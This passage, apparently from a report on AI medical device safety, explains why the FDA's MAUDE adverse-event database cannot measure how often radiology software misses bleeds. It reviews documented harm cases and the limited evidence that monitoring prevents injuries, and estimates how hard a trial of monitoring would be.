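The FDA keeps reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 through 2023 to AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Only two reports fell under QAS, the FDA's code for radiology triage software such as a bleed detector.

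Two reports in 14 years can't be a realistic count of missed findings, because the product tested in the American teleradiology practice missed 384 bleeds there alone. Most such misses do no harm, because a radiologist reads the scan anyway. An individual miss also doesn't look like a malfunction, since even a detector that meets its specification misses some bleeds. At 90% sensitivity, it is expected to miss 20 of the example hospital's 200 bleeds. If sensitivity falls to 70%, it misses 60, but none of them looks different from the original 20, so the fault is visible only in the rate of misses.

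MAUDE can't be used to calculate how often a product misses a bleed, because it doesn't record how many scans the product has read. Nobody can tell whether 60 reports come from 600 patients with bleeding or 6,000. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. Even if radiologists reported every missed bleed, an analyst couldn't tell from those fields whether most came from one hospital after it replaced a scanner.

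Reports can help identify faults that are obvious from a single case, such as a flipped image or an alert sent to the wrong person. Babic and colleagues describe two reports of a monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the maker could look for the fault straight away. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a conscientious maker may file more of them and some events go unreported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a planned review, lists reasons for under-reporting: staff may not connect an event with the device, may not know how to report it, or may work where people seldom report anything.

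### Documented cases of harm

The clearest case of a missed finding in these sources involves HeartFlow, which uses CT scans to estimate blood flow in the arteries of the heart. According to Babic and colleagues, a patient had a negative result in January 2019 and later developed serious chest pain. Another CT scan showed that the first result was wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a procedure to examine the arteries. HeartFlow reported the event as an injury, then concluded that one of its analysts had made the mistake and that the software had worked properly. No independent investigator checked that conclusion before the report entered the database.

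Other reports offer weaker evidence that a diagnostic imaging model injured a patient. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes an ultrasound product that allegedly misidentified parts of a fetus. Modern Diplomacy's summary of the investigation, *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026), identifies the product as Sonio Detect and says the report about it mentioned no harm to a patient. The same article gives a total of at least 1,401 reports about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a system that guides surgeons' instruments. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits, and the owner says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

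Lin and colleagues counted 489 adverse events for 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death, but the device did not necessarily cause every event in the database. Babic and colleagues read both reports classed as deaths in their own data, and the evidence did not point to the device in either case. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis in which 16% of 266 reports about machine-learning devices described actual harm. They note that such reports rarely separate the AI's role from that of the hardware, the data transfer and the people using it.

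None of these sources documents a patient injury that an investigator traced to a finding an imaging model missed. This is weak reassurance, because such an injury would be very hard to trace. In the earlier example, radiologists who saw the model's output overlooked 12 of the bleeds it missed, instead of the 6 they would have overlooked without it. A reviewer who examined all 12 cases could not tell which six patients would have been diagnosed in time without the software. Nobody reports the six other bleeds that the software helped radiologists find. Only a comparison between groups of patients can reveal either effect.

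### Whether the checks themselves prevent harm

No study in these sources shows that a subgroup audit or a monitoring programme led to fewer injured patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin write that evidence that AI governance in general reduces patient harm "remains limited", and they recommend treating such controls as safeguards that still need testing. In the closest evidence they cite on monitoring, researchers followed a model that predicts kidney injury over time, found that its performance had drifted, and showed that updating the model could improve it. The effect on patients remains unknown.

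Researchers seldom look for harm even when they study AI in live use. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found no severe events attributed to the AI, but only 2 of the studies had planned in advance how to monitor adverse events. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reports that studies rarely defined or counted harms such as false positives and automation bias. Both reviews cover family medicine, so they provide little evidence about radiology departments.

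One programme outside imaging shows why researchers need to check whether a model's errors harm patients, not just count the errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system.

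A trial of monitoring itself would be difficult. Suppose 100 hospitals like the example hospital use the bleed detector for a year, and half are randomly assigned to monitor it closely. In each group, sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% at five hospitals, and close monitoring ends the problem six months sooner. About 73 patients at each affected hospital in the monitoring group avoid a delay, or 364 in all. If one delay in 20 causes a lasting injury, monitoring prevents about 18 injuries.

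Each group would have about 36,400 patients with bleeding. If 30% of them die or are left disabled whatever the software does, that is nearly 11,000 people per group, and the two groups would typically differ by about 100 by chance. Researchers could not detect the 18 prevented injuries against that variation. The 364 delays would be easier to detect, because the number of missed bleeds would typically differ by only about 65 by chance, before allowing for differences between hospitals. Researchers could therefore test whether monitoring leaves fewer patients with bleeding in the normal queue, if radiologists also reread scans at the hospitals without monitoring, where nobody would otherwise count the misses.
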